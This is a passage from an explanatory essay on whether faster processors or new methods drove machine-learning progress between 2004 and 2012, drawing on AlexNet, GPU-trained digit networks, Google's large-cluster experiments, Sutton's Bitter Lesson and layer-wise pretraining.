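# Faster processors or new ideas: what drove progress in machine learning between 2004 and 2012

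## What changed in machine learning between 2004 and 2012

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2004 the leading methods were fairly small classifiers, and researchers decided by hand what those classifiers would measure in an image. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with a little over half the error rate of the runner-up, and within a year or two most computer-vision researchers had switched to networks of the same kind.

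The people who did the work disagree about how much of this progress came from faster processors and how much from new ideas, and some have given different answers in different years. To weigh their answers, a reader needs to know how a neural network learns and why the learning takes so much arithmetic.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit takes some numbers x₁, x₂, … as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

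output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is a constant, the unit's bias. For decades the usual f was an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The first layer receives the raw input (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel), each later layer receives the outputs of the layer below it, and the last layer has one unit for each possible answer. The values of the weights and biases determine what the network can do.

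The weights start as small random numbers, so an untrained network merely guesses. To train it, the computer feeds in an example with a known label, say a photograph of a leopard, and expresses the mismatch between output and label as a single number, the error E. It then works out, for every weight, how much E would change if that weight moved a little. This quantity is the slope ∂E/∂w. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

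w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

The number ε is the learning rate, and the whole procedure, repeated over many examples, is gradient descent.

Finding the slopes is the hard part, because a network may have millions of weights and nudging them one at a time would take millions of runs per example. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one backward sweep. A weight's effect on the error is easy to calculate at the last layer. For a weight one layer further down, the computer multiplies the weight's effect on the units above by those units' effect on the error, and it repeats this layer by layer down to the input. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM, calls the algorithm a consequence of the chain rule of calculus. Several people had found it before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the version that made it famous in the 1980s. The core procedure was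 therefore about twenty years old by 2004, and the winning network of 2012 used it too.

Training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it once. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, runs a few streams of instructions very quickly. A GPU, or graphics processor, does thousands of simple operations at once. Early GPUs were developed mainly for video games, but they suit neural networks well because the units in a layer all do the same kind of sum and none needs another's result.

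### The field around 2004

Neural networks were out of fashion in 2004, and support vector machines (SVMs) and boosting led the field. An SVM treats examples as points in space and finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, often small decision trees, and trains each new one to focus on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) compared ten methods, including neural networks. According to its conclusion, as quoted in the FastML blog post *What is better*, boosted trees performed best overall after calibration (adjusting their scores to behave like probabilities). Random forests, which also combine decision trees, were a close second.

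Conference acceptances give a crude measure of how unpopular neural networks had become. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" (SVMs) were more likely to be. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports this at the start, but its own neural networks achieved the best result then known on the standard test of handwritten digits, with 0.4% error against 0.6% for the best SVM in its comparison.

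In computer vision, researchers first designed features, which were measurements they expected to be informative, and an algorithm then learned how much weight to give each one. This method was still in use in 2012. The Oxford team's entry in that year's ImageNet contest took two kinds of measurement from small patches all over an image: SIFT descriptors, which summarise the directions of edges, and colour statistics (ImageNet, 2012). It used a statistical technique, the Fisher vector, to condense each kind into a list of about 135,000 numbers per image. It then joined the two lists and passed the result to a set of SVMs, one for each class of object, which were the only part of the system that learned from the labels. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) later wrote that conventional methods were limited in their ability to process raw data.

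Networks that learned from raw pixels already existed. The important type was the convolutional network, which Yann LeCun developed at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. It slides a small grid of weights across the whole image, so it uses the same few weights at every position. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, tested one on objects absent from its training data, shown against plain backgrounds. Its error rate was about 7%, compared with about 13% for SVMs. On highly cluttered images, the SVM was impractical and the convolutional network had an error rate of 14%.

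Malik, who was one of the sceptics, has described why the mainstream stayed unconvinced. The remaining enthusiasts, among them Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, had put a lot of their effort into learning from unlabelled data, which had brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. Vision researchers dismissed the collections of small images on which networks did well, such as the MNIST digits, as "toy datasets". They also believed that networks could not match their own hand-designed features and architectures. Malik remembers telling Hinton that he would have to produce results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used.

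A good enough result could settle Malik's doubts, and one did, but others objected to neural networks on grounds that no result could have answered. In a prologue added to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

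### AlexNet

The result came in the ImageNet competition, a yearly contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. The organisers give every team the same set of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs, in 1,000 classes, and withhold the labels of the test images. A program may name five classes for each test image, and its top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

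| Year | Entry | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, winner | Average of six models on hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe, winner | Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo, runner-up | Several classifiers on Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto, supplied data only | Average of five convolutional networks | 16.4% |
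| 2012 | University of Toronto, extra training data | Average of seven convolutional networks | 15.3% |

The Toronto team, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, entered under the name SuperVision, but their network is now known as AlexNet. Its error rate is usually given as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That comparison slightly overstates its lead, because two of the seven networks behind the 15.3% had also trained on a larger release of ImageNet with 15 million images. With the supplied data alone, the error rate was 16.4%, and even a single network's 18.2% would have won easily. The best hand-designed systems had improved by only about two points since 2010, while AlexNet improved on them by nearly ten at once, though comparisons across years are rough because the organisers changed some of the classes. In ImageNet's own analysis, AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all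 categories.

AlexNet has eight layers of learned weights. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, so every unit in those three takes input from every unit in the layer below. The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour image and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes. It has about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters (weights and biases).

A network of this size would not have been possible without convolution. AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 units and the input image consists of 150,528 numbers, so connecting every unit to every number would take about 44 billion weights. The layer instead slides 96 small grids of weights, each 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, across the image, which takes fewer than 35,000 weights.

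The training run followed the recipe above with a few additions. For each step the computer averaged the slope over a batch of 128 images and then applied the rule

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·∂E/∂w, then w ← w + v

The term v is momentum, which carries nine-tenths of each step over to the next and smooths the descent. The middle term shrinks every weight slightly. Krizhevsky initially set ε to 0.01, and the team manually divided it by ten three times, each time after progress on a separate set of images stalled.

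Two further features matter for the dispute about causes. First, the units used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), instead of an S-shaped curve. This made training several times faster. Second, the team took steps to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large model to memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. They trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and they used dropout, a new technique that switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on another being active.

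Training went through the 1.2 million images roughly 90 times, for a total of about 108 million image presentations. At 128 images per step, every weight was updated some 840,000 times. This took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. The team used two because the network did not fit into the three gigabytes of memory on one. Each card has a theoretical peak of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the two could have done at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time, and real programs fall well short of the peak.

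AlexNet was the most visible success of its kind, though not quite the first. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* disputes the claim that vision researchers had ignored convolutional networks until 2012, noting that a group of these networks running on GPUs won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with about half the error of human readers. Speech recognition improved in the same year. Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Comes of Age* (2013) reports that Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut the error on a standard benchmark to about 16%, from about 24%, where it had been stuck for more than a decade. Whatever caused these gains was therefore not limited to one laboratory or one kind of data.

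### What had been wrong with backpropagation

If backpropagation was well known by 1986, why did it take until 2012 to produce a result like this? Hinton (2015), in the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, writes that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about its failure, and lists what he takes to be the real reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
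2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the initial weights badly.
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the function f.

The possible causes of the progress are data, hardware, and two ideas: better initial weights and the ReLU. Both ideas address a problem with backpropagation, which multiplies slopes together layer by layer. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a unit whose summed input falls there passes almost no signal to the layers below. Badly chosen initial weights can push many units into that region, or make the signal fade as it passes through the layers. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, however large.

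The list is limited as evidence because it is one participant's judgement in round numbers, and it does not rank the causes. "Millions" and "thousands" show how far short each ingredient fell in 1986, not how much it contributed later. Hinton's account has also shifted. In Communications of the ACM in 2013 he gave three reasons and did not mention the non-linearity. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave only two, more labelled data and far more computation, and in their epilogue they called the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Data and computing power appear in every full version of the list, but the ideas vary between versions.

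A more basic difficulty is that Hinton is explaining a gap of about 25 years, while this report covers eight. A problem that was serious in 1986 may have been mostly fixed by 2004, in which case fixing it cannot explain the progress that followed.

If computers became a million times faster between 1986 and 2012, and did so at a steady rate, they sped up by a factor of roughly 14,000 before 2004 and roughly 70 in the eight years after. The steady rate is a big assumption, because the move from CPUs to GPUs falls within those eight years and could make their share a good deal larger. For labelled photographs of objects, by contrast, most of Hinton's factor of "thousands" comes from the period after 2004. Caltech 101, a standard collection from 2004, had 101 classes, and Russakovsky and colleagues note that researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images of each, or between 1,500 and 3,000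 in total. The competition's 1.2 million images are 400 to 800 times as many.

ReLUs reached this line of work in 2010, within the period. It is less clear whether the choice of initial weights counts as a change, because Simard and colleagues started from small random numbers in 2003 and AlexNet did the same in 2012. Much of the research in between went into pretraining, which gives a network better starting weights by first training it layer by layer on unlabelled data. AlexNet's five main networks did not use pretraining.

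### The two claims

Researchers were crediting both faster hardware and new methods well before AlexNet. In 2003, Simard and colleagues noticed that their networks did better than similar ones from eight years earlier, and suggested that this might be because hardware had become about thirty times faster and because they had used an error function that trained more quickly. In a slide from *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, LeCun (2006) attributed the reunion of computer vision and the study of biological vision to "(1) Machine Learning, (2) Moore's Law" (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip).

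Even with two causes identified, we still have to ask whether either was enough by itself. Let E(m, h) be the lowest top-5 error anyone could reach using methods from year m on hardware from year h. We know that E(2012, 2012) is about 16% on the supplied data. The dispute is about E(2004, 2012), the lowest error that 2004 methods could have reached on 2012 hardware.

- **Hardware alone** says that the methods of 2004, on the machines of 2012, would have produced the results of 2012. E(2004, 2012) is about the same as E(2012, 2012).
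- **New ideas** says that they would not. E(2004, 2012) is clearly higher.

The second claim is only the denial of the first, so someone who holds it can still think that hardware was important, and even that the methods of 2012 would have been useless on the machines of 2004. Whether they would have been is a separate question, about E(2012, 2004). If both mixed cases give poor results, then the progress needed both new methods and faster hardware.

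Testing whether faster hardware alone was enough requires choosing which methods from 2004 to run and which images to train them on. It seems very unlikely that hardware alone would have been enough for the leading methods of 2004. The runners-up of 2012 still fed hand-designed features to simple classifiers, and even with eight more years of refinement and modern computers, their error rate was around 26%. The claim is only interesting if it is about a less popular method, the convolutional network of LeCun and Simard, made much larger. It seems fairest to train the old methods on the 1.2 million photographs used in 2012, since a poor result might otherwise be due to the data. But using those photographs means accepting that faster machines were not sufficient by themselves and that the dataset was a third cause.

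The answer also depends on what counts as hardware. AlexNet ran on GPUs, so the term has to cover GPUs as well as CPUs. A GPU also needs software to train a network. Krizhevsky and colleagues list their highly optimised GPU program among their paper's contributions, and one can reasonably count it as either part of the new hardware or a new idea.

The answer matters to forecasters. The speed and price of processors have followed fairly regular trends for decades, and these are easy to extrapolate. Ideas have no natural unit and arrive at irregular intervals. If faster hardware alone drove progress, a careful forecaster in 2004 could have used the hardware trend to predict roughly when the convolutional networks of the day would outperform other methods, and the same procedure should work for later progress. If new ideas were necessary, the hardware trend gives at best the earliest date at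 which a result becomes affordable, and the actual date depends on when somebody has the right idea.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The error of deep convolutional networks fell by a further factor of three by 2015, but they credit better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances" in their epilogue. The improvement therefore does not show whether faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would have been enough.

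## The case that faster hardware was enough

The case that faster hardware was enough starts from the age of the methods. In 2004, backpropagation was about twenty years old, and convolutional networks trained with it were about fifteen. If the learning procedure stayed the same while the results improved enormously, something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is the number of operations a laboratory could run.

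The argument also assumes that a bigger network, trained for longer by the same procedure, keeps improving. Many researchers in 2004 would have denied this, because they believed that backpropagation failed in networks with many layers as the error signal faded before reaching the lower ones. If they were right, a faster computer would only have produced the same poor results sooner. But if the earlier networks had simply not trained for long enough, faster hardware was enough to fix the problem.

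### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, tested whether deep networks trained by plain backpropagation really failed or just needed more training time. Their 2010 paper, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the MNIST benchmark, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Other researchers had tried increasingly complicated methods on MNIST, such as elaborate SVMs, combinations of SVMs with neural networks, and convolutional networks with pretraining.

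Cireşan and colleagues used fully connected networks with no convolution. The units had a tanh activation function, and the weights started as small random numbers. The researchers updated the weights after each image, gradually lowered the learning rate, and did not use momentum or pretraining.

The one refinement was that the program deformed every image afresh before each pass through the training set. It rotated or sheared the digit a little, stretched it, and applied an "elastic" distortion that imitates the uncontrolled movements of a hand, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice.

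The group trained five networks on a single graphics card, a GTX 280, which ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than the computer's 2.66 GHz CPU. The last column below is the measured time multiplied by 40.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Time on the GPU | Time on the CPU at 1/40 of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 hours | 74 days |
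| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 hours | 180 days |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, the lowest published error at the time. It trained in just under five days on the card and would have taken an estimated 176 to 187 days on the CPU. This estimate accounts for the smaller, tenfold speedup in deforming the images, and assumes that deformation took between 3% and 10% of the running time, as it did in the group's similar experiments a year later.

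A researcher could wait half a year for one network to train, but nobody knows in advance which network will work, so several have to be tried. Training all five on the CPU would have taken about 20 months. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that CPU cores were at least 20 times slower in the late 1990s, when researchers first tried networks of this kind on MNIST. At that speed, the best network alone would have needed more than ten years.

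The bottom row of the table is the most direct evidence on the old doubts about depth. That network had nine hidden layers and S-shaped units, so the fading signal should have badly impaired its learning, yet it got 99.56% of the test digits right. For this task, more training time was enough to overcome the problem.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded from all this that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They estimated that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. They hedged their conclusion with "may" and added in parentheses that the future will belong to methods combining the best of both. Even so, it is about as close as anyone who worked on these systems came to saying that hardware was enough.

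### How much the digits prove

At first sight, the history of the benchmark supports this view. Simard and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.40% in 2003 with a convolutional network. Over the next seven years, other groups lowered that only to 0.39%, using a convolutional network with pretraining. A network trained with an old algorithm on a graphics card then beat all of these results.

But error rates of 0.35% and 0.40% differ by only five misclassified digits. Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better than the earlier ones, though it is hard to see how it could be. In the case most favourable to their claim, the new network's 35 mistakes were all among the 40 that the 2003 network made. The two networks would then disagree about five digits, and the new one would get all five right. If the networks were equally good, a split this lopsided would still turn up one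 time in sixteen.

MNIST also had very little room left for improvement. Many of the 35 misread digits are ambiguous even to a person, and the network's second guess was correct for 30 of them. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013) reports that the same laboratory later reduced the error to about 0.2%, roughly what people achieve. No method or machine could have produced a gain on MNIST anything like the ten points AlexNet gained on ImageNet.

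A better test is to compare two plain networks, neither of which used convolution. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had also trained a plain network, using elastic deformations and a single hidden layer of 800 units, and its error was 0.70%. The plain network of 2010 used the same basic method on a much larger scale and had half the error. Little besides scale could account for the difference, so this is the clearest evidence on the digits for the hardware view.

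The same pair of papers shows that a new idea could reduce error almost as much as seven years of hardware progress. On the computers of 2003, switching from a plain network to a convolutional one cut the error from 0.70% to 0.40%. Seven years later, a graphics card allowed a plain network to reach 0.35% without convolution, so convolution and computing power were largely substitutes.

Deforming the training images mattered even more. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report that small networks of 800 hidden units had errors of about 1.8% when trained on undeformed images and about 0.7% when trained on deformed ones. They write that "deformations proved essential" to keep the networks with up to 12 million weights from overfitting.

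This is a serious objection to the claim that the backpropagation of the 1980s needed only a faster computer. It doesn't affect the claim about 2004 to 2012, because Simard and colleagues had already published their elastic deformations in 2003. The hardware view is right for handwritten digits, because the methods of 2004, run on the hardware of 2010, matched the best results of 2010. Whether the same holds for tasks that were further from being solved is still an open question.

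### The GPU-trained networks of 2011

The Lugano group soon moved on to harder images and brought back convolution. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on GPUs, again by simple backpropagation. They matched their own record on the digits and reported the best published results on two sets of object images, with errors of 2.53% on NORB, which LeCun and colleagues had introduced in 2004, and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The deeper networks did better than the shallower ones.

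These runs also give an idea of how much training convolution saves. The convolutional network got below 1% error on the digits after three passes through the training set, while the big plain networks had needed 20 to 30. The saving in arithmetic may differ, because a pass through a convolutional network may take more or less arithmetic than a pass through a plain one.

The traffic-sign contest took place later that year. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, reports an error rate of 0.56% for the winning group of networks, compared with 1.19% for people. The closest rival neural network made three times as many errors, and the best non-neural method made six times as many.

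Schmidhuber, who led the work in Lugano, attributes the progress more to faster hardware than to new ideas. In his 2013 timeline, he describes the leading image-recognition networks as combinations of "two ancient concepts": backpropagation, which he dates to about 1970, and an architecture that Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1979. LeCun and colleagues had combined the two by 1989. The Lugano group's 2010 digit record, he writes, became possible "mainly by boosting computing power".

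Schmidhuber has a stake in this history. He says he is obsessed with assigning credit properly, and the paper's main subject is a system he built in 1991. The older the essential ideas are, the more credit goes to people who were already working then. The dates can be checked, and they support him. But "mainly" is a judgement, and he also mentions in passing that the winning systems used additional tricks from the 1990s and 2000s.

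### Sixteen thousand processors

If a lack of computing power had held neural networks back, a company with a great deal of it should have been able to make rapid progress. Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google tried this in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), training a network for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The network had a billion trainable connections, while other large networks at the time had around 10 million.

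"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) began from a conjecture close to the hardware view. Training took so long that researchers shrank their networks and datasets to finish in a reasonable time, and the paper conjectured that this was partly to blame for poor results. The researchers therefore scaled up the network, the dataset and the computing power together. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from its own internal features and needs no labels, on 10 million frames from YouTube videos.

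Le and colleagues then looked for individual units that responded to particular things. The best unit for faces could tell them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, although no training images had been labelled as faces. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%.

The comparisons are better evidence about causes than the headline result. Le and colleagues ran three older methods on the same 1,000 machines for the same three days. Two were earlier kinds of deep autoencoder, with three and six layers, and the third was K-means, a simple way of sorting image patches into clusters. The best units these produced scored between 70.9% and 72.5% on faces. The best of 100,000 patches cut from training images and used as templates, with no learning, scored 74%. The large cluster did not help methods that could not make use of it. Researchers tend to tune their own method more than the ones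 they compare it with, and K-means worked from shrunken images, but the gap between the new method and the older ones is wide.

Le and colleagues then added labels and trained the network to recognise all of ImageNet's categories, a far harder test than the competition's 1,000 classes. The figures below are the share of images for which the first guess was right. The AlexNet figure and the best earlier result of 2012 come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

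| System | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result before Google's | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, random initial weights | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, with pretraining | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| Best published result before AlexNet's | 21.9% | – |
| AlexNet with one extra layer | 32.6% | – |

The 15.8% in the last column was the figure that drew attention, since it was a relative improvement of 70% over the previous best. The column for 10,000 categories is less flattering. With random initial weights, the billion-connection network did slightly worse than a system built on Fisher vectors. It took pretraining, on the same cluster, to put it ahead, and by late 2012 another method had overtaken it. (The teams split the images differently, so small differences mean little.)

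AlexNet then did far better, though its main training runs used only two graphics cards and it had 60 million weights to Google's billion. The difference came largely from method. Google's network did not share weights across the image, so it had to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image, and much of its computation went into unlabelled video. AlexNet used convolution and learned directly from the labels. Both were possible in 2004, but some of AlexNet's other methods, such as the ReLU and dropout, were not yet available. The comparison therefore shows that more hardware could not make up for a worse method, but it leaves open whether the better method had to be a new one.

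Using so many machines also took some invention. Le and colleagues had to restrict each unit to a small region of the image, partly to reduce traffic between machines. They also trained several copies of the network at once, each sending its updates without waiting for the others. Dean, Corrado and colleagues describe the software and the algorithms behind it in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). They claim only that the ability to train large models can "dramatically improve performance".

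A Google engineer who was not among the authors reacted more strongly, writing that "raw computation is now the key limiting factor for machine learning" in *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the week the team presented its work in 2012. For the previous twenty years or more, the engineer argued, progress had had little to do with Moore's law, because SVMs and boosting led the field and nobody had a good use for a machine a million times faster. On this account, hardware became the bottleneck only once there were methods that could use more of it. The engineer also expected that a datacentre from 2050 would not solve machine learning straight away, since much algorithmic progress was still to come, and mentioned hearing Hinton talk the day before about a big advance called dropout.

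Researchers could soon train networks this large without Google's cluster. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each. The Register (2013) put the cost at about $20,000, against about $1 million for Google's equipment. One of the networks, with 1.8 billion weights, had a unit that recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy.

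Coates and colleagues then did what the hardware view recommends. They kept the method, used 16 machines and trained a network about six times larger, with 11.2 billion weights. It did worse on all three tests:

| Best unit for | Always guessing "no" | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

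The result surprised the researchers. Tuning helped slightly, but they thought it possible that "new algorithms or analysis methods will be needed" for networks of this size. One experiment is limited evidence, particularly as the network was never trained to detect faces or cats, and a single unit is an odd measure of what a whole network has learned. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the premise that a bigger network trained by the same procedure always does better.

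### Enough, or only necessary?

Most people quoted in support of the hardware view made a weaker claim. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that for deep networks to shine, "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They are claiming that more computation was necessary, not that it was enough, and they name labeled data as a need too.

Elsewhere in the prologue they go further: "With enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. Here they are comparing learning in general with hand-programming in general, and they assume that a powerful learning procedure is already available, so this is not quite the claim of sufficiency it sounds like. Their original paper includes a small measurement of the benefit of extra hardware. AlexNet spread over two graphics cards had a top-5 error 1.2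 percentage points lower than a version on one card with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. This probably understates the benefit a little, because the smaller network was more than half the size of the larger one. Even so, 1.2 points is a modest part of the 10.9 points by which AlexNet's winning entry beat the runner-up.

The broadest statement of the view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay written seven years after AlexNet. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve their methods by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at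 first. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Built-in knowledge then gets in the way, because it tends to make a method more complicated and less able to use the extra computation. Eventually a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it.

Sutton's examples come from several fields. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later took this trend further. In vision, convolutional networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

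Sutton writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". The events of 2012 fit this claim well, because AlexNet, which learned its own features, had gained more from better hardware than systems with hand-designed features had.

Yet Sutton acknowledges that using computation takes a method. In his account, researchers' built-in knowledge proved a waste of time once massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". Somebody had to think of search, self-play and statistical models of speech. His lesson is about which kind of idea to pursue, and progress may still have had to wait for new ideas of that kind. He also does not say how long that wait should be, so his lesson cannot settle what happened between 2004 and 2012.

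Convolution also fits Sutton's argument poorly. He presents it as one of the few notions that modern networks keep, but it builds in human knowledge about images, that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave this as a reason for using it, writing that a model for so complex a task needs a lot of prior knowledge to make up for the data it lacks. The plain digit networks of 2010, which had no convolution, are a better example of Sutton's lesson than AlexNet is.

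Sutton's essay supports the claim that faster hardware was enough, but only if the right method already existed in 2004. For handwritten digits it did, as Cireşan and colleagues showed by running it. No one discussed here showed this for the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet competition.

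## The case that new ideas were needed

In 2004, researchers who added layers to an ordinary neural network often found that it got worse. According to Hinton's 2015 slides, this was one reason people in machine learning had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s. Between 2006 and 2012, researchers proposed four main remedies: layer-by-layer pretraining, better-scaled starting weights, the ReLU and dropout. The case for new ideas is that the results of 2012 depended on at least some of these remedies. Without them, training on a graphics card would have produced a large network that barely learned or memorised its training images.

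### Why the error signal fades

The problem is easiest to see in a chain with one unit per layer. Unit i takes the output zᵢ₋₁ of the unit below, forms the sum sᵢ = wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and outputs zᵢ = f(sᵢ). A small change in the lowest weight alters z₁, which alters z₂, and so on up to the error E. By the chain rule, the slope for the lowest weight in a chain of ten units is

∂E/∂w₁ = z₀ · f′(s₁) · w₂f′(s₂) · w₃f′(s₃) ⋯ w₁₀f′(s₁₀) · ∂E/∂z₁₀

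where z₀ is the input and f′ is the slope of f. The signal that reaches the bottom is a product with one factor per layer, so it shrinks exponentially with depth if the factors are below 1 and grows exponentially if they are above 1.

Suppose f is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Its slope is f(1 − f), which is at most 0.25. If the weights are near 1, each layer shrinks the signal at least fourfold, and ten layers shrink it by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. If every unit's output is 0.9, the slope is only 0.09 and the factor for ten layers is nearly 30 billion.

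The slope for the last weight already contains one of these ten small factors, so the first layer learns at least 4⁹ (about 260,000) times more slowly than the last if their inputs are of similar size. A higher learning rate for the whole network doesn't help, because the upper layers would overshoot. Larger weights can offset the small slopes (a weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25), but they also push the sums towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero.

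Schmidhuber credits his student Sepp Hochreiter with discovering and analysing this problem of vanishing or exploding gradients (the gradient is the full set of slopes) in 1991, 13 years before 2004.

The chain exaggerates the difficulty for many real networks. A tanh unit has a slope of up to 1, and a layer with many units adds up the signals from many paths. Cireşan's group trained nine hidden layers of tanh units on digits without any of the four remedies. In his slides, Hinton also makes an exception for convolutional networks, which could make use of several layers even in the 1990s. AlexNet was a convolutional network.

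### Training one layer at a time

Pretraining gets round the fading signal by training each layer separately, without labels, so that the signal never has to cross more than one layer. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, built their network out of restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units v, which hold the image, and a layer of hidden units h. A hidden unit switches on with probability

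P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = 1/(1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ))

The same weights, used in the opposite direction, turn a pattern of hidden units back into an image. Training repeats four steps:

1. Set the visible units to a training image and switch the hidden units on or off at random with these probabilities.
2. Use the hidden units to compute a reconstruction of the image.
3. Use the reconstruction to compute the hidden units again.
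4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩⁰ − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩¹).

The first pair of brackets measures how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together for real images, and the second measures this for reconstructions. The weights stop changing, on average, when the two are equal. The computer then freezes the layer and uses its outputs as the training images for the next one. Once every layer has reasonable weights, a final stage of fine-tuning adjusts all the weights together.

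Hinton and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the procedure, adding a layer never lowers a bound on the probability the model assigns to the training images. The four steps above simplify that version and lack this guarantee, so the evidence for them is experimental.

They tested it on a version of the MNIST task that gives the network no information about which pixels are neighbours. A network with three hidden layers and 1.7 million weights had an error rate of 1.25%, compared with 1.51% for the best network trained by backpropagation and 1.4% for an SVM. The whole run took about a week, and the layer-by-layer stage ran on a single 3 GHz processor, so the gain did not come from a graphics card or a cluster.

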